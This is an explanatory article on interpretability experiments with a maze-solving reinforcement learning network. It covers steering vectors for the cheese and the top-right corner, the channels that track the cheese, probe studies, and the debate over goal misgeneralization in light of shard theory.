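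Part of that gap has an unrelated cause. In one of their two models, every attempt to remove a connection failed because the test mazes contained more connections than the model could handle. Adding a connection worked 35 per cent of the time in that model. The other model could handle longer lists, so it provides the fair comparison. Adding worked better there too, and Spies and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence.

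This conflicts with the maze team's result less than it seems to, because "adding" means different things in the two experiments. Spies and colleagues switched on a feature that was off, while the maze team increased a signal that was already on. The maze equivalent of Spies and colleagues' experiment would be to add a cheese vector for a position with no cheese, and on Grietzer's account the mouse should head for that empty square. The team's edits to the cheese-tracking channels come close to this and often draw the mouse to empty squares. The two experiments also differ in what they remove. Subtracting the cheese vector takes away the cheese's effect on all 128 channels at once, whereas setting one feature to zero may leave the same information available elsewhere in the model.

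*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, reports that in a closer relative of the maze network, switching off the pursuit of a target was easier than switching it on. The network is a smaller convolutional one trained on Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects coloured keys to open locks and reach a gem. In the relevant layers, strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the experimenter set the activations in a region to zero, the agent avoided that region, whichever object was there. Editing 13 of a layer's 32 channels was enough for this to work every time.

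Raising an activation could also draw the agent to that spot, but this mostly took values above the 99.9th percentile of what the network normally produces. Similarly, in the cheese network, an ordinary-sized subtraction hides the cheese, but attracting the mouse through one channel takes an abnormally large value. But steering towards or away from a particular object, as the maze team had done, was far less effective on the Heist agent than adding one constant to every activation in a layer. This is probably because the Heist network uses the same channels for all the objects and distinguishes them by activation strength.

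### The dispute over layers

If subtraction works by hiding the cheese, it should work at other layers too. A reader of the March write-up predicted that it would work at almost any layer. The reader argued that subtracting the difference at the pixel level just removes the cheese from the image, so the mouse must behave as if there were none. The same should be true at later layers as long as the network is still decoding the image. The layer where subtraction stops working would therefore show where the network starts to plan its moves.

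Turner, however, recalled in reply to another reader that he had tried the subtraction at every layer and got good results only at the edited one. He thought it didn't really work elsewhere but added that he hadn't checked recently.

The algebra supports the reader's view for the layers nearest the picture. The cheese changes the same pixels by the same amounts wherever the mouse is, so D(s) equals D(start) and the error is zero. The error is still zero after the first convolution, which is a weighted sum of pixels. After that, each convolution widens the windows, and each ReLU or pooling step is another place where the effects of the mouse and the cheese can interact. The error should therefore tend to grow with depth, so it is hard to see why subtraction would fail early in the network and then succeed halfway through.

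Turner was relying on memory and had chosen the layer by looking for an interesting effect, so his recollection is weak evidence against the arithmetic. Nobody appears to have published a layer-by-layer test, which would only require repeating the 100-maze measurement at each layer.

There is better reason to expect failure late in the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, the student project on the last convolutional layer, found channels there that indicate which way to go. High activations in channel 121 mean that the path to the cheese leads up. In channel 73 they mean it leads right, and in channel 21 they mean it leads down or left. The high activations in channel 121 appear only around the mouse.

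Suppose the path to the cheese leads up from the starting square, and someone computes a cheese vector at this layer. Much of the vector would consist of "up" activations around the starting square. If the mouse later overshot the cheese and needed to go back down, subtracting the vector would remove those "up" activations but leave the "down" activations around the mouse's current square unchanged. D(s) and D(start) would have little in common, so the mouse would probably still go to the cheese.

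So at some point in the seven convolutions after the edited layer, the network combines the positions of the mouse and the cheese into a direction. The Heist study found a similar order using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a layer's activations. Its probes identified the object the agent was pursuing with 99.3 per cent accuracy at the third convolutional layer probed. Accuracy for the direction of movement rose from 42.7 per cent one layer earlier to 63.6 per cent at that layer, and peaked at 67.3 per cent in the second dense layer. The two stages overlap, since guessing the direction would give only about 25 per cent.

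It is less clear that planning begins where subtraction fails. Wider windows and repeated ReLUs would eventually make the subtraction fail even in a network that reacts to its surroundings without planning. A successful edit at some layer also doesn't mean that planning hasn't started by then.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a counterexample to that inference in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The experimenters used probes to find vectors that represent parts of the agent's plan, and added them at chosen squares in specially built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route, but the edits made it take the long one, whichever layer of the network they were applied to. So a vector that represents a planned route can change the agent's behavior in layers that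 contain the plan, where a vector that represents only an object's position might not. Using the cheese vector to look for planning would require comparing it, layer by layer, with a vector for the direction of the mouse's next move.

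## The channels that carry the cheese's location

The cheese vector covers all 128 channels of the edited layer, so subtracting it doesn't show which channels matter. The team also wanted finer control over the mouse than making it ignore the cheese. Mini had built a maze editor for moving walls and cheese, and Turner had built a viewer that redrew the activations after each change. Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector altered and noticed channel 55.

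### From one channel to eleven

On a 16×16 plot, channel 55 has a small patch of positive numbers at the cheese's position and mostly negative numbers elsewhere. Moving the cheese left moves the patch left. Grietzer set the whole channel to zero and redrew the arrows in dozens of mazes. The pull towards the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and nothing else about the mouse's behaviour seemed to change.

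Subtracting the entire cheese vector has a far larger effect, so channel 55 can't be the only channel that matters. Turner and Grietzer inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven whose high values follow the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues describe the network's representation of the cheese as redundant, because several channels hold the same information.

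We should expect the patch to move with the cheese, because a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. A channel that responds to cheese in one place will respond to it almost anywhere, which is presumably why these channels respond to cheese in the bottom left, where it never appeared during training. It would be more interesting if the eleven channels responded to little besides cheese. Plots can't establish that, because a channel might also depend on something less visible, such as the walls around the cheese.

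### Swapping in activations from another maze

The team tested their claim that the eleven channels affect the mouse's moves only through the cheese's position in the picture. They used resampling, a technique from causal scrubbing, a method for checking claims about what part of a network computes. If the claim is right, replacing the channels' activations with those from any other maze with cheese in the same position should not change the mouse's moves.

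1. Take a maze and generate a second one with different walls. In one version of the test, the cheese is in the same position in both pictures. In the other version, it is somewhere else.
2. Run the network on the second maze and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on the first maze as far as the edited layer. Overwrite the eleven channels with the stored activations and leave the other 117 alone.
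4. Let the remaining layers compute the action probabilities, and compare these with the unedited ones.

Unlike setting a channel to zero, this gives the later layers values that the network produces in ordinary mazes.

Mini and colleagues ran the test in 200 mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of cases when the second maze had its cheese in the same position, and in 40 per cent when the cheese was elsewhere. They conclude that the channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, and weakly through other things.

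The 40 per cent probably understates how much the location matters. A new cheese position may lie along the same branch of the maze as the old one, in which case the best move is the same. The mouse may also ignore the new position. When Mini and colleagues used activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The other 117 channels also still reflect the real cheese. The 11 per cent may overstate the disruption, because a tiny disturbance can change the most probable action when two actions are almost equally likely.

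A second measure is the average change in action probabilities across every open square, using the first 30 seeds. As a control, the team also resampled eleven randomly chosen channels from outside the cheese-tracking group. For this measure, the second maze in the "random" condition could have its cheese anywhere.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same position | Cheese in a random position |
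|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position makes a difference for the first group and hardly any for the second, as the team expected. But if the cheese-tracking channels carried only the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from a maze with cheese in the same position should change almost nothing. Doing so changed the probabilities by 0.88 per cent, more than replacing channels about which the team had made no claim. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than they would expect from their hypothesis.

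The Cheese Vector suggests that the chosen channels may have an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves, so that any disturbance to them has a larger effect. There was some evidence for this. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18 per cent with the cheese in the same position and 0.31 per cent with it elsewhere, while both figures were 0.06 per cent for channel 52, a randomly chosen comparison. A larger influence would explain why the figure for the cheese-tracking channels can exceed the control, but not why it is well above zero. The channels must also carry other information that affects the mouse's moves, or the later layers must react to irrelevant variation in them.

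Mini and colleagues also point out that many tiny changes and a few large ones can produce the same average. This matters a great deal in a maze because most squares are corridor, where the cheese's position has little bearing on the next move. A 19×19 maze has 199 open squares. If a replacement shifted the probabilities by 0.5 on five of them and left the rest unchanged, the average change would be 1.26 per cent, although the mouse might well end up somewhere else. The decision-square measure covers only the square where the choice arises, so it is more informative than the average.

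The procedure may have weakened the second result further. Mini and colleagues describe generating a new pair of mazes for each channel. In the random condition, the eleven channels could therefore have indicated eleven different cheese positions, leaving the mouse no single new place to go.

### Steering the mouse with one activation

Turner suspected that moving the positive activations in channel 55 would change where the mouse went. The experimenter picks a target square, finds the corresponding position on the 16×16 grid, and sets channel 55's activation there to +5.5 in every forward pass. The other 32,767 activations at the layer stay as they are. The mouse often walks to the target and ignores the real cheese, which is still in the image. Mini and colleagues call this retargeting the policy.

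The team tuned the value 5.5 by hand on the maze with seed 0. They also replaced the whole channel with an artificial grid that was −0.2 everywhere except at the target. The mouse went to the target about as well as before and was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the grid had erased the patch of positive values there. So the exact pattern of negative values in channel 55 seems to matter little.

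Raising an activation in channel 88, which also tracks the cheese, has a similar effect to raising one in channel 55. Channel 42 tracks the cheese too, but it seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, and the team didn't find out how to use it reliably.

Retargeting also fails in some mazes. In seed 0, it works reliably for targets in the top half of the maze and less well for those in the bottom half. The team also published three randomly generated mazes without selecting for good results, and retargeting failed completely in one of them, even when they edited all eleven channels.

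To measure how well retargeting works, Mini and colleagues used the geometric mean mentioned earlier, which they call the normalized path probability. If the shortest path from the start to the target has *t* steps, and p₁, p₂, …, pₜ are the probabilities of the correct move at each step, then

normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Suppose a path has four steps and the correct moves have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The mouse walks straight to the target with probability 0.07, and the normalized path probability is 0.52.

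The researchers removed the cheese from the first 100 mazes, targeted every open square in turn and averaged the results. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 raised it to 0.695.

Both numbers are probabilities per step, not success rates. If every step of a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk it without a pause or wrong turn about once in 6,000 attempts. At 0.695, it would do so about once in 1,450 attempts. It would reach the target much more often than that, because it can hesitate or turn back and still arrive. The gap of 0.048 per step is larger than it looks because it compounds over the path. But removing the cheese also made the task easier in one respect, since no real cheese could draw the mouse away from the target.

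The unedited mouse already tends to walk towards the top right, so it would score well on many targets along the way. To account for this, Mini and colleagues also divided the edited mouse's score by the unedited mouse's score for the same target. In this comparison they edited only the seven of the eleven channels that they call effective. The ratio was above 1 at every distance from the path to the top-right corner, so the edit helps even for targets where the mouse would rarely go without it.

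Those targets are still the hardest to reach. The probability of retargeting the mouse falls as the target gets further from the path between the starting square and the top-right corner, and as mazes get larger. In March the team had guessed that retargeting would work better in larger mazes, after seeing one large maze where it worked well.

Real cheese has a similar limitation, since the mouse more often ignores cheese that is far from the corner. The network seems to weigh an artificial signal in the cheese-tracking channels the same way it weighs a real one. The channels supply a location, and the later layers determine whether the mouse goes there.

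### What the eleven channels leave out

Putting real cheese on the target square works better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues argue that if the eleven channels were the whole mechanism, editing them should work about as well as moving the cheese. They infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they didn't find.

This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the edit is crude and could have less effect than real cheese even if no channels were missing. Real cheese produces a patch of values that differs in shape and strength from channel to channel, whereas the edit raises one position to the same value in all eleven. The grid is also coarser than the maze, so the edit can't always target the exact square intended.

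Resampling would give a fairer comparison. The experimenter could run the network on the same maze with cheese at the target, copy only the eleven channels' activations into the run without cheese, and compute the same path probabilities. Any remaining difference from the result with real cheese would have to come from the other 117 channels. Similarly, the experimenter could subtract only the part of the cheese vector in the eleven channels. If the probability of the move toward the cheese then fell most of the way from 0.81 to 0.03, those channels would account for most of the vector's effect.

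### Where distance begins to matter

Alejandro Aristizabal later studied what happens to information about the cheese's location after the edited layer of the same network. The study, published in September 2024, is listed on LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page. Aristizabal wanted to know why cheese seems to influence the mouse only from nearby, and used 15×15 mazes with no internal walls so that only the positions of the mouse and the cheese varied.

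Aristizabal trained probes to tell from a layer's activations whether the maze contained cheese. The training data covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions, and half the examples had no cheese. To see how concentrated the information was, Aristizabal limited each probe to the activations most strongly correlated with the presence of cheese. A probe needed more than 100 activations to do well after the network's first residual block, and more than 50 after the second. At the edited layer, which comes after the third block, one activation was enough.

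That result probably depends on the size of the maze. An activation in the middle of the edited layer depends on a part of the picture about 10 grid positions across, or 15.6 maze squares. A 15×15 maze in the middle of the picture just fits inside that area. In a 25×25 maze, no single activation at this layer could reveal cheese in every position, because cheese in some positions would be too far away to affect it. The activation that the probe used is unlikely to work like those in channel 55, which turn positive only when the cheese is close to their position.

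Probes could also detect the cheese at every later layer, wherever the mouse was, although accuracy fell to about 90 per cent at the final layer. Lost information therefore doesn't explain why the mouse ignores distant cheese. But a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information it detects, so Aristizabal measured how much the cheese changes each layer's activations.

Aristizabal kept the cheese in the bottom-left corner and moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal, one square at a time. At each step, for many layers, Aristizabal subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese and measured the size of the difference, adjusted for the size of the layer. The same subtraction produces the cheese vector.

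In the early layers, the size of the difference the cheese made hardly depended on where the mouse was. In the third IMPALA block, after the edited layer, it began to depend on how far the mouse was from the cheese, and this dependence was strongest in the dense layer. There the difference was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and considerably smaller when the mouse was about four squares away diagonally (eight moves in a maze without walls).

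The algebra of the subtraction doesn't determine how much the cheese's effect on the edited layer changes as the mouse moves. Aristizabal's measurements suggest that it changes little, which would explain why a vector from the starting square works so well across the maze and would support the hypothesis that subtraction hides the cheese. But the measurements aren't conclusive, because two differences can have the same overall size and still consist of different numbers.

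The range of four squares may not hold in other settings. Aristizabal measured it with cheese in the corner furthest from where the cheese was during training. Mini and colleagues had found that cheese has more influence when it is near the top right, so the range may well be longer there. Mazes without walls are also unlike any the network was trained on. In the middle of a maze with no walls or cheese, the mouse's arrows showed no clear preference for the top right or any other direction.

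A second set of probes estimated the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese. At the edited layer, a probe using 10,000 activations accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in distance. Even a single activation gave a fairly good estimate one residual block into the third IMPALA block. The edited layer contains the positions of both objects, so a large enough probe can calculate the distance even if the network hasn't yet done so. The more compact signal in the next block is better evidence that the network itself computes something like distance. That signal appears where the mouse's distance starts to affect the cheese's influence. Aristizabal didn't edit it to see whether the mouse's behaviour would change.

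### Channels that indicate a direction

By the last convolutional layer, some channels indicate which way to move. Jan Betley found them in the student project mentioned earlier, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*. Betley published it in July 2023 as a final project for ARENA, a training programme for people moving into AI safety research.

Betley's method resembles the one used to compute the cheese vector, but it varies a wall instead of the cheese. He made two mazes that differed in a single wall square, so that the way to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. He then looked for activations that differed between them, and channel 121 stood out. To test it, he rotated both mazes to get eight pictures. The channel's activations added up to more than 35 in the two pictures where the way to the cheese led up, and to no more than 10.4 in the other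 six.

Betley next looked at decision squares in 25×25 mazes where this sum was above 30. He took 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, as in training, and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere.

| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Way to the cheese leads up | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| Way to the corner leads up | 0.5% | 60.9% |
| Mouse's most probable move is up | 99.7% | 95.1% |

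A high value in channel 121 has much the same effect through the final layers in both sets of mazes, making the mouse more likely to go up. In the training region, going up leads to the cheese. Elsewhere, the channel more often indicates the direction of the corner, and the mouse goes there. Betley cautions that the contrast is somewhat exaggerated because decision squares in the first set are closer to the cheese and the corner on average.

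The eleven channels at the edited layer track the cheese wherever it is, so the network's goal misgeneralization seems to begin after it has located the cheese, somewhere in the seven convolutions between the two layers, as it turns locations into directions. Channel 121 becomes less likely to indicate the way to the cheese as the cheese gets further from the top-right corner. The network has therefore largely weighed the cheese against the corner before the dense layer combines information from the whole maze.

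In the mazes with cheese elsewhere, the mouse went against channel 121 in 4.9 per cent of cases. In nearly all of those cases, the path to the cheese did lead up, but the mouse took the other path, to the corner. This fits Betley's hypothesis that many components each push towards a particular move and the final layers add up the pushes. If so, other channels must have outweighed channel 121 in those mazes. A commenter on the post said this account resembled shard theory, in which several influences become active in different situations and jointly produce a decision.

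The table shows only a correlation. The evidence that the channel causes the upward moves comes from the experiment described earlier. When Betley set the channel to zero, the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner in 52 per cent of runs, up from 40. He used 15×15 mazes because the mouse almost never reaches cheese in that corner of a 25×25 maze. This edit removes one source of bad directions, whereas retargeting gives the mouse a new destination.

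Betley also set 16 of the layer's most important channels to zero at once in one of his original mazes. The arrows changed a lot but would still have led the mouse to the cheese, which suggests that the directions, like the cheese's location, are spread over many channels. He didn't consider it a very good test, because some channels in this layer never come near zero. Channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero gives the final layers a value they never normally receive. Swapping in activations from another maze, as Mini and colleagues did at the edited layer, would avoid that problem.

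## A second vector, for the top-right corner

The cheese vector could have been a lucky find, since few things that might influence a network's decisions are as easy to isolate as cheese. Turner hoped the method was more general. In January 2023, based on results from a few mazes, he estimated a 60 per cent chance that the same kind of edit would work in language models. But he failed that month to find vectors for anything other than cheese, and on 4 March he lowered his estimate to 35 per cent for that reason, according to the log that Mini and colleagues published.

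A colleague told Turner that if the method was so general, he should be able to find more than one vector in the maze network. Turner agreed, and decided he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find a second within a day. He thought for five minutes and sketched an idea. He gave it a 30 per cent chance of working on the first try, and it worked. By 9 March his estimate for language models was back up to 65 per cent, partly because of new results that presumably included this one.

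Some vectors didn't work, and Turner doesn't say how many he tried or what they were for. Lisa Thiergart, who helped organise the project, had also searched for a top-right vector before this one was found. The maze results therefore show that the method can work for more than cheese, but not how often a new vector is likely to work.

### Opening a path to the corner

The idea came from Grietzer's observation that the closer the mouse can get to the top-right corner, the more it tends to go to the top right. An experimenter can change how close the mouse can get by editing the maze's walls, much as they can delete the cheese.

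Turner took a maze and made a copy with an extra corridor leading to the extreme top-right corner. The mouse stayed on its starting square in both, and the cheese stayed where it was. The rest of the recipe is the same as for the cheese vector. In the same notation, with m⁺ for the maze with the added corridor, the top-right vector is

T(m, c) = A(m⁺, c, start) − A(m, c, start)

and the edited activations are A(m, c, s) + α · T(m, c). This time the useful coefficient is +1. (The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper has the two terms the other way round and leaves the cheese out of the modified maze. This looks like a slip, since their appendix describes the same order as Turner does.)

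The corridor has to connect to the rest of the maze. Turner found that an isolated open square in the corner was not enough. The edited layer may respond to whether the mouse can reach the corner, or the corridor may work because it changes more of the picture than one square does. Testing a corridor of the same length, blocked by a single wall square, would distinguish these explanations.

When the mouse is on its starting square, adding the vector gives exactly the activations for the maze with the corridor, because the activations for the original maze cancel. Elsewhere, as with the cheese vector, the match is exact only while the mouse is far enough from the corridor. The mouse is still in the original maze, which doesn't have the corridor.

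### What adding the vector does

In seed 0, the unedited mouse stops well short of the corner, and adding the vector takes it all the way there. Most of the arrows that change are in the upper right quarter of the maze. That area is probably close enough to the corridor for the match to be approximate, so the result there doesn't follow from the algebra. The vector also makes the mouse much more likely to go to the corner in seed 2. In seed 22, the unedited arrows lead into a dead end, and the edited ones lead towards the top right.

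Adding the vector changed nothing in seed 1, a small maze. Turner reports that smaller mazes are usually, though not always, less affected, and doesn't know why. This impression comes from looking at individual mazes, so it may be wrong. The team formed a similar impression about retargeting the same way, and measurements didn't support it.

Besides presenting pictures, Mini and colleagues measured the probability of moving toward the corner at the decision squares of 100 mazes, and found that adding the vector greatly increased it.

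Turner also varied the coefficient in seed 0:

| Coefficient | Effect on the mouse in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | In the right-most column, goes up instead of down |
| 10 | Mostly as without the edit, but more likely to go up in the right-most column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left from every square |

Turner calls the attraction "highly algebraically modifiable" and suggests adding half the vector for a little extra attraction and one or two times the vector for more. The table supports this only up to a coefficient of about 1. Larger coefficients don't increase the attraction further, and Mini and colleagues found tuning no more useful here than for the cheese vector. Oddly, the network still works with ten times the vector added, which Turner lists among the things he can't explain.

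At 20 the action probabilities, in his words, "crumble into garbage". But the arrows still lean down and left, away from the corner, whereas they scattered when the team added random numbers to the activations. A reader of Turner's post suggested that the later layers respond roughly in proportion to an edit within some range, then switch to a different regime. That would fit the table, but it describes the pattern more than it explains it, and five settings in one maze aren't enough to locate the boundaries between regimes.

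### Using one maze's vector in another

The cheese vector transfers to another maze only if the cheese is in nearly the same position. The top-right vector seems to transfer more easily. Adding seed 0's vector in seed 2 sent the mouse to the corner and past the cheese. In seed 28 the same vector didn't quite get the mouse to the corner, and Turner describes its effect as "go up and then right". Mini and colleagues say that transfer often works, but they don't give a rate.

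A vector from a small maze can have strange effects in a large one. When Turner added seed 1's vector in seed 60, the mouse navigated competently to the middle of the maze. The same vector had done nothing in seed 1, so a vector can evidently contain a usable signal even if it has no effect in the maze it came from.

Turner was puzzled that the vector isn't specific to one maze, since he would have expected information about the corner and the walls to be entangled. One possible explanation is that both vectors are tied to a position in the picture. Cheese can be anywhere, so two random mazes rarely have it in the same spot, but the top-right corners of two large mazes are always close together. A small maze is surrounded by solid wall, so its corner is nearer the middle of the picture. A vector that marked that spot would draw the mouse to the middle of a larger maze, as in seed 60.

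This explanation is untested, and three transfers are too few to establish it. An easy test would be to compute top-right vectors from mazes of increasing size and add each one in the same large maze. If the explanation is right, the mouse's destination should move steadily from the middle towards the corner.

### Adding one vector and subtracting the other

The two edits can also be made together:

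A(m, c, s) + T(m, c) − C(m, c)

In the maze that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the cheese vector alone makes the mouse ignore the cheese, and adding the top-right vector alone attracts it to the corner. Doing both has both effects. The team hadn't expected this and had thought the two vectors might interfere destructively. The result excited Turner because *n* vectors that combine cleanly, each either used or left out, give 2ⁿ combinations.

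The evidence for combining the vectors is limited to selected examples, and the 100-maze measurement doesn't cover the combination. In an appendix heading, Mini and colleagues claim only that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere. Turner goes further in the post, describing the effects as roughly additive.

There are also two reasons to expect little interference between the vectors. First, if the cheese is far enough from the added corridor, the two vectors change different activations, so any interference would have to arise in later layers. Second, both vectors push the mouse toward the corner at the decision square. Subtracting the cheese vector alone often makes that move nearly certain, so the top-right vector should have little effect there. Its separate effect should be visible mainly later, in whether the mouse goes all the way to the corner.

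A reader proposed a proper test. Let f be the next few layers after the edited one, let x be the activations there, and define

diff(a, b) = f(x + a · C + b · T) − f(x)

The effects are additive if diff(a, b) = diff(a, 0) + diff(0, b). From the published examples, the reader guessed that this holds approximately when a is negative, b is positive and neither is too large. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this. It would be most informative in mazes with the cheese close to the corner, where the two vectors overlap.

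### A path that isn't there

Subtracting the top-right vector has almost no effect. In seeds 0 and 2 the arrows barely changed, and across Mini and colleagues' 100 mazes the probability of the move toward the corner did not fall. The pattern is reversed for the cheese vector, which had little effect when added.

This is again partly because the move toward the corner is already improbable in most mazes, so its probability has little room to fall. But the mouse passes the cheese by in many mazes, and if the subtraction had weakened the pull of the corner, the effect should have been easy to see there.

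Turner had no explanation, but a commenter on his post suggested that the vector changes the network's perception but not its values. The two mazes used to compute the vector differ only in whether there is a path to the corner, so adding the vector may make the network respond as if that path were open.

The commenter illustrated this with a deliberately crude model: the mouse scores each destination by x + y, plus a bonus of 10 for cheese. Suppose the cheese is at (14, 4) and the best other square the mouse can reach is (16, 10). The cheese scores 28 and the square scores 26, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If a path to the corner at (16, 16) seems to be open, the corner scores 32 and the mouse heads there, even though it still scores destinations the same way.

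Another commenter used the same idea to explain the asymmetry. Adding the vector makes the network represent a path that doesn't exist. Subtracting it changes nothing, because the network didn't represent that path to begin with. In the crude model, the best reachable square after subtraction is still (16, 10) and every score stays the same.

If the vector instead altered the weight on going up and right, raising that weight from 1 to 1.5 would also send the mouse past the cheese, by a score of 39 to 37. But lowering it to 0.5 should bring the mouse back to the cheese in some of the mazes where it normally goes to the corner, and subtracting the vector doesn't seem to do that.

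The algebra gives this reading some support, because for both vectors the edit that works is the one that imitates a change in the picture. On the starting square, adding T gives the activations for the maze with the corridor. Subtracting T there gives 2A(m, c, start) − A(m⁺, c, start), which needn't correspond to any picture of a maze. For the cheese vector, subtraction gives the activations for a real picture, the maze without the cheese, and addition needn't.

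It also follows that subtracting T can sometimes have an effect. If the mouse starts in the maze with the corridor, subtracting T on the first square must restore the original maze's activations, and with them the weaker tendency towards the corner that Grietzer had noticed. The asymmetry between adding and subtracting T therefore depends on which maze the mouse is in.

One reader doubted the perceived-path explanation, suggesting that the network might represent the path but use it mainly to compute a "top-right affinity", a general tendency to go that way. Subtracting a vector for that affinity should weaken it whether or not there is a path, so the perceived-path explanation works only if the edited layer comes before the network computes the affinity. The reader predicted that the results might change at a later layer, where the network is more likely to represent an affinity than a path.

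The same reader asked what "representation of a path" meant, but the discussion under the post ended without an answer. The phrase could mean that one can reconstruct the whole route from the activations, or only that some activation correlates with whether a path exists. An easy first step would be to look for activations that correlate with how close the top-right-most reachable square is to the corner.

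Mini and colleagues are closer to the affinity account. They hypothesize that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the top-right corner and that adding the vector raises it. This fits the effect of addition but makes the failure of subtraction harder to understand, because it should also be possible to lower the priority. The hypothesis of a global cheese motivation had the same problem explaining the cheese vector.

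Turner thought it reasonable to say that the vector makes the network "want" the corner more, if that means only that the vector influences the policy to steer towards the corner in some contexts. He added that he could imagine changing his mind. This definition is so broad that a false signal of an open path would also count as wanting.

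## Whether the edit changes a goal or a perception

Mini and colleagues describe their results in terms of goals. They conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the maze, and that its representations of these goals are redundant, distributed and retargetable. These terms summarize the channel experiments, in which several channels track the cheese, no single channel accounts for the mouse's pursuit of it, and editing one can send the mouse somewhere else.

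But a representation of where the cheese is could have all three properties without being a goal. Someone who walks past a bakery because its sign is covered still likes bread. Similarly, if subtracting the cheese vector only stops the network from detecting the cheese, the network's goals are unchanged.

### What shard theory claims

Shard theory starts from the idea that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, mainly for use in similar situations. The theory therefore predicts that training will produce many context-dependent influences, called shards, instead of one fixed objective.

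When a reader of the team's March post couldn't see how the maze work related to the theory, Turner listed several of the theory's claims. It holds that agents have multiple goals, which different contexts activate. One can predict which goal will be active from how closely a situation resembles those in which the agent earned reward. Each goal consists of smaller circuits, or "subshards", that an experimenter can influence separately. One can also use an agent's history of rewards to predict which goals it will form.

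The mouse's choices between cheese and corner provide evidence about the first two claims, and the edits to single channels provide evidence about the third. The experiment provides less evidence about the fourth, because the team mostly studied one already-trained network. But Turner did make one prediction before the project began, that cheese would attract the mouse more when it was close in a straight line, even after controlling for the number of steps to reach it.

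Turner also argues that the network is a counterexample to the common view that training selects a goal that maximises reward, and that other tendencies of the learning process only break ties. Going to the top-right 5×5 region doesn't maximise reward, because the mouse still has to find the cheese within it. Always going to the cheese would maximise reward, but the network didn't learn to do that in general. Turner concludes that it learned several partial goals, not all of which maximise reward on their own. A reader doubted that anyone holds the tie-breaking view, since it implies that networks would memorise their training data.

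The argument does not rule out a single goal with two stages, such as "go to the top right, then find the cheese", which would earn full reward in training. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested something similar on a maze network from the same family. They put the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese in the bottom left. The probability of moving down was about 51 per cent, and that of moving left, towards the cheese, was less than 10 per cent. They tested only one maze, but the two-stage goal also fails to explain why the *n* = 5 mouse often fetches cheese long before it nears the corner.

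### Which distances predict the choice

If context determines which goal the mouse pursues, features of the maze should predict whether it reaches the cheese. Grietzer tested this with logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of an outcome by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding the results. A negative coefficient on a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is larger.

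The March analysis used 8,000 mazes to fit the coefficients and 2,000 to test them. Its four features predicted the outcome correctly 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The October paper kept three of the features and reached 82.4 per cent, against a baseline of 71.4.

| Distance | March coefficient | October coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | −2.786 | −1.405 |
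| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −1.084 | −0.577 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 |
| Decision square to top-right region, straight line | +1.326 | Not used |

A reader of the March post warned that the coefficients of correlated features can be misleading and can even have the wrong sign. A regression estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant. If two features nearly always rise together, there are few mazes in which only one of them rises, so many pairs of coefficients fit the data about equally well.

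The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor, which for two features with correlation *r* is

1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.886²) ≈ 4.65

Statisticians often treat values above 4 as a warning. At the value here, the correlation makes each coefficient's standard error about 2.2 times what it would otherwise be.

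Grietzer and Turner therefore checked whether the coefficients' signs were stable. They started with 11 features and kept the six that each beat the baseline on their own. They fitted these six together on 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the three features in the October column never changed sign. The paper lists one of the three with a positive coefficient in this analysis, presumably by mistake. They also tried 200 random subsets of features and a second set of 10,000 mazes.

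The fourth March feature had a positive coefficient, meaning that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from the top-right region. The team had expected the opposite. When they used the feature alone, its sign was negative, but it predicted slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". They concluded that the positive sign was a statistical artefact. One reader thought the sign made sense, because a long walk to the corner might discourage the mouse from going there, just as a long walk to the cheese does. That may be true, but a sign that appears only alongside correlated features is poor evidence for it.

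The three remaining features aren't equally well supported. Dropping the distance from cheese to corner reduces accuracy from 82.4 to 75.9 per cent, whereas dropping either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. There is also evidence from edited mazes that the number of steps matters. When Mini and colleagues lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became far less likely to pursue the cheese.

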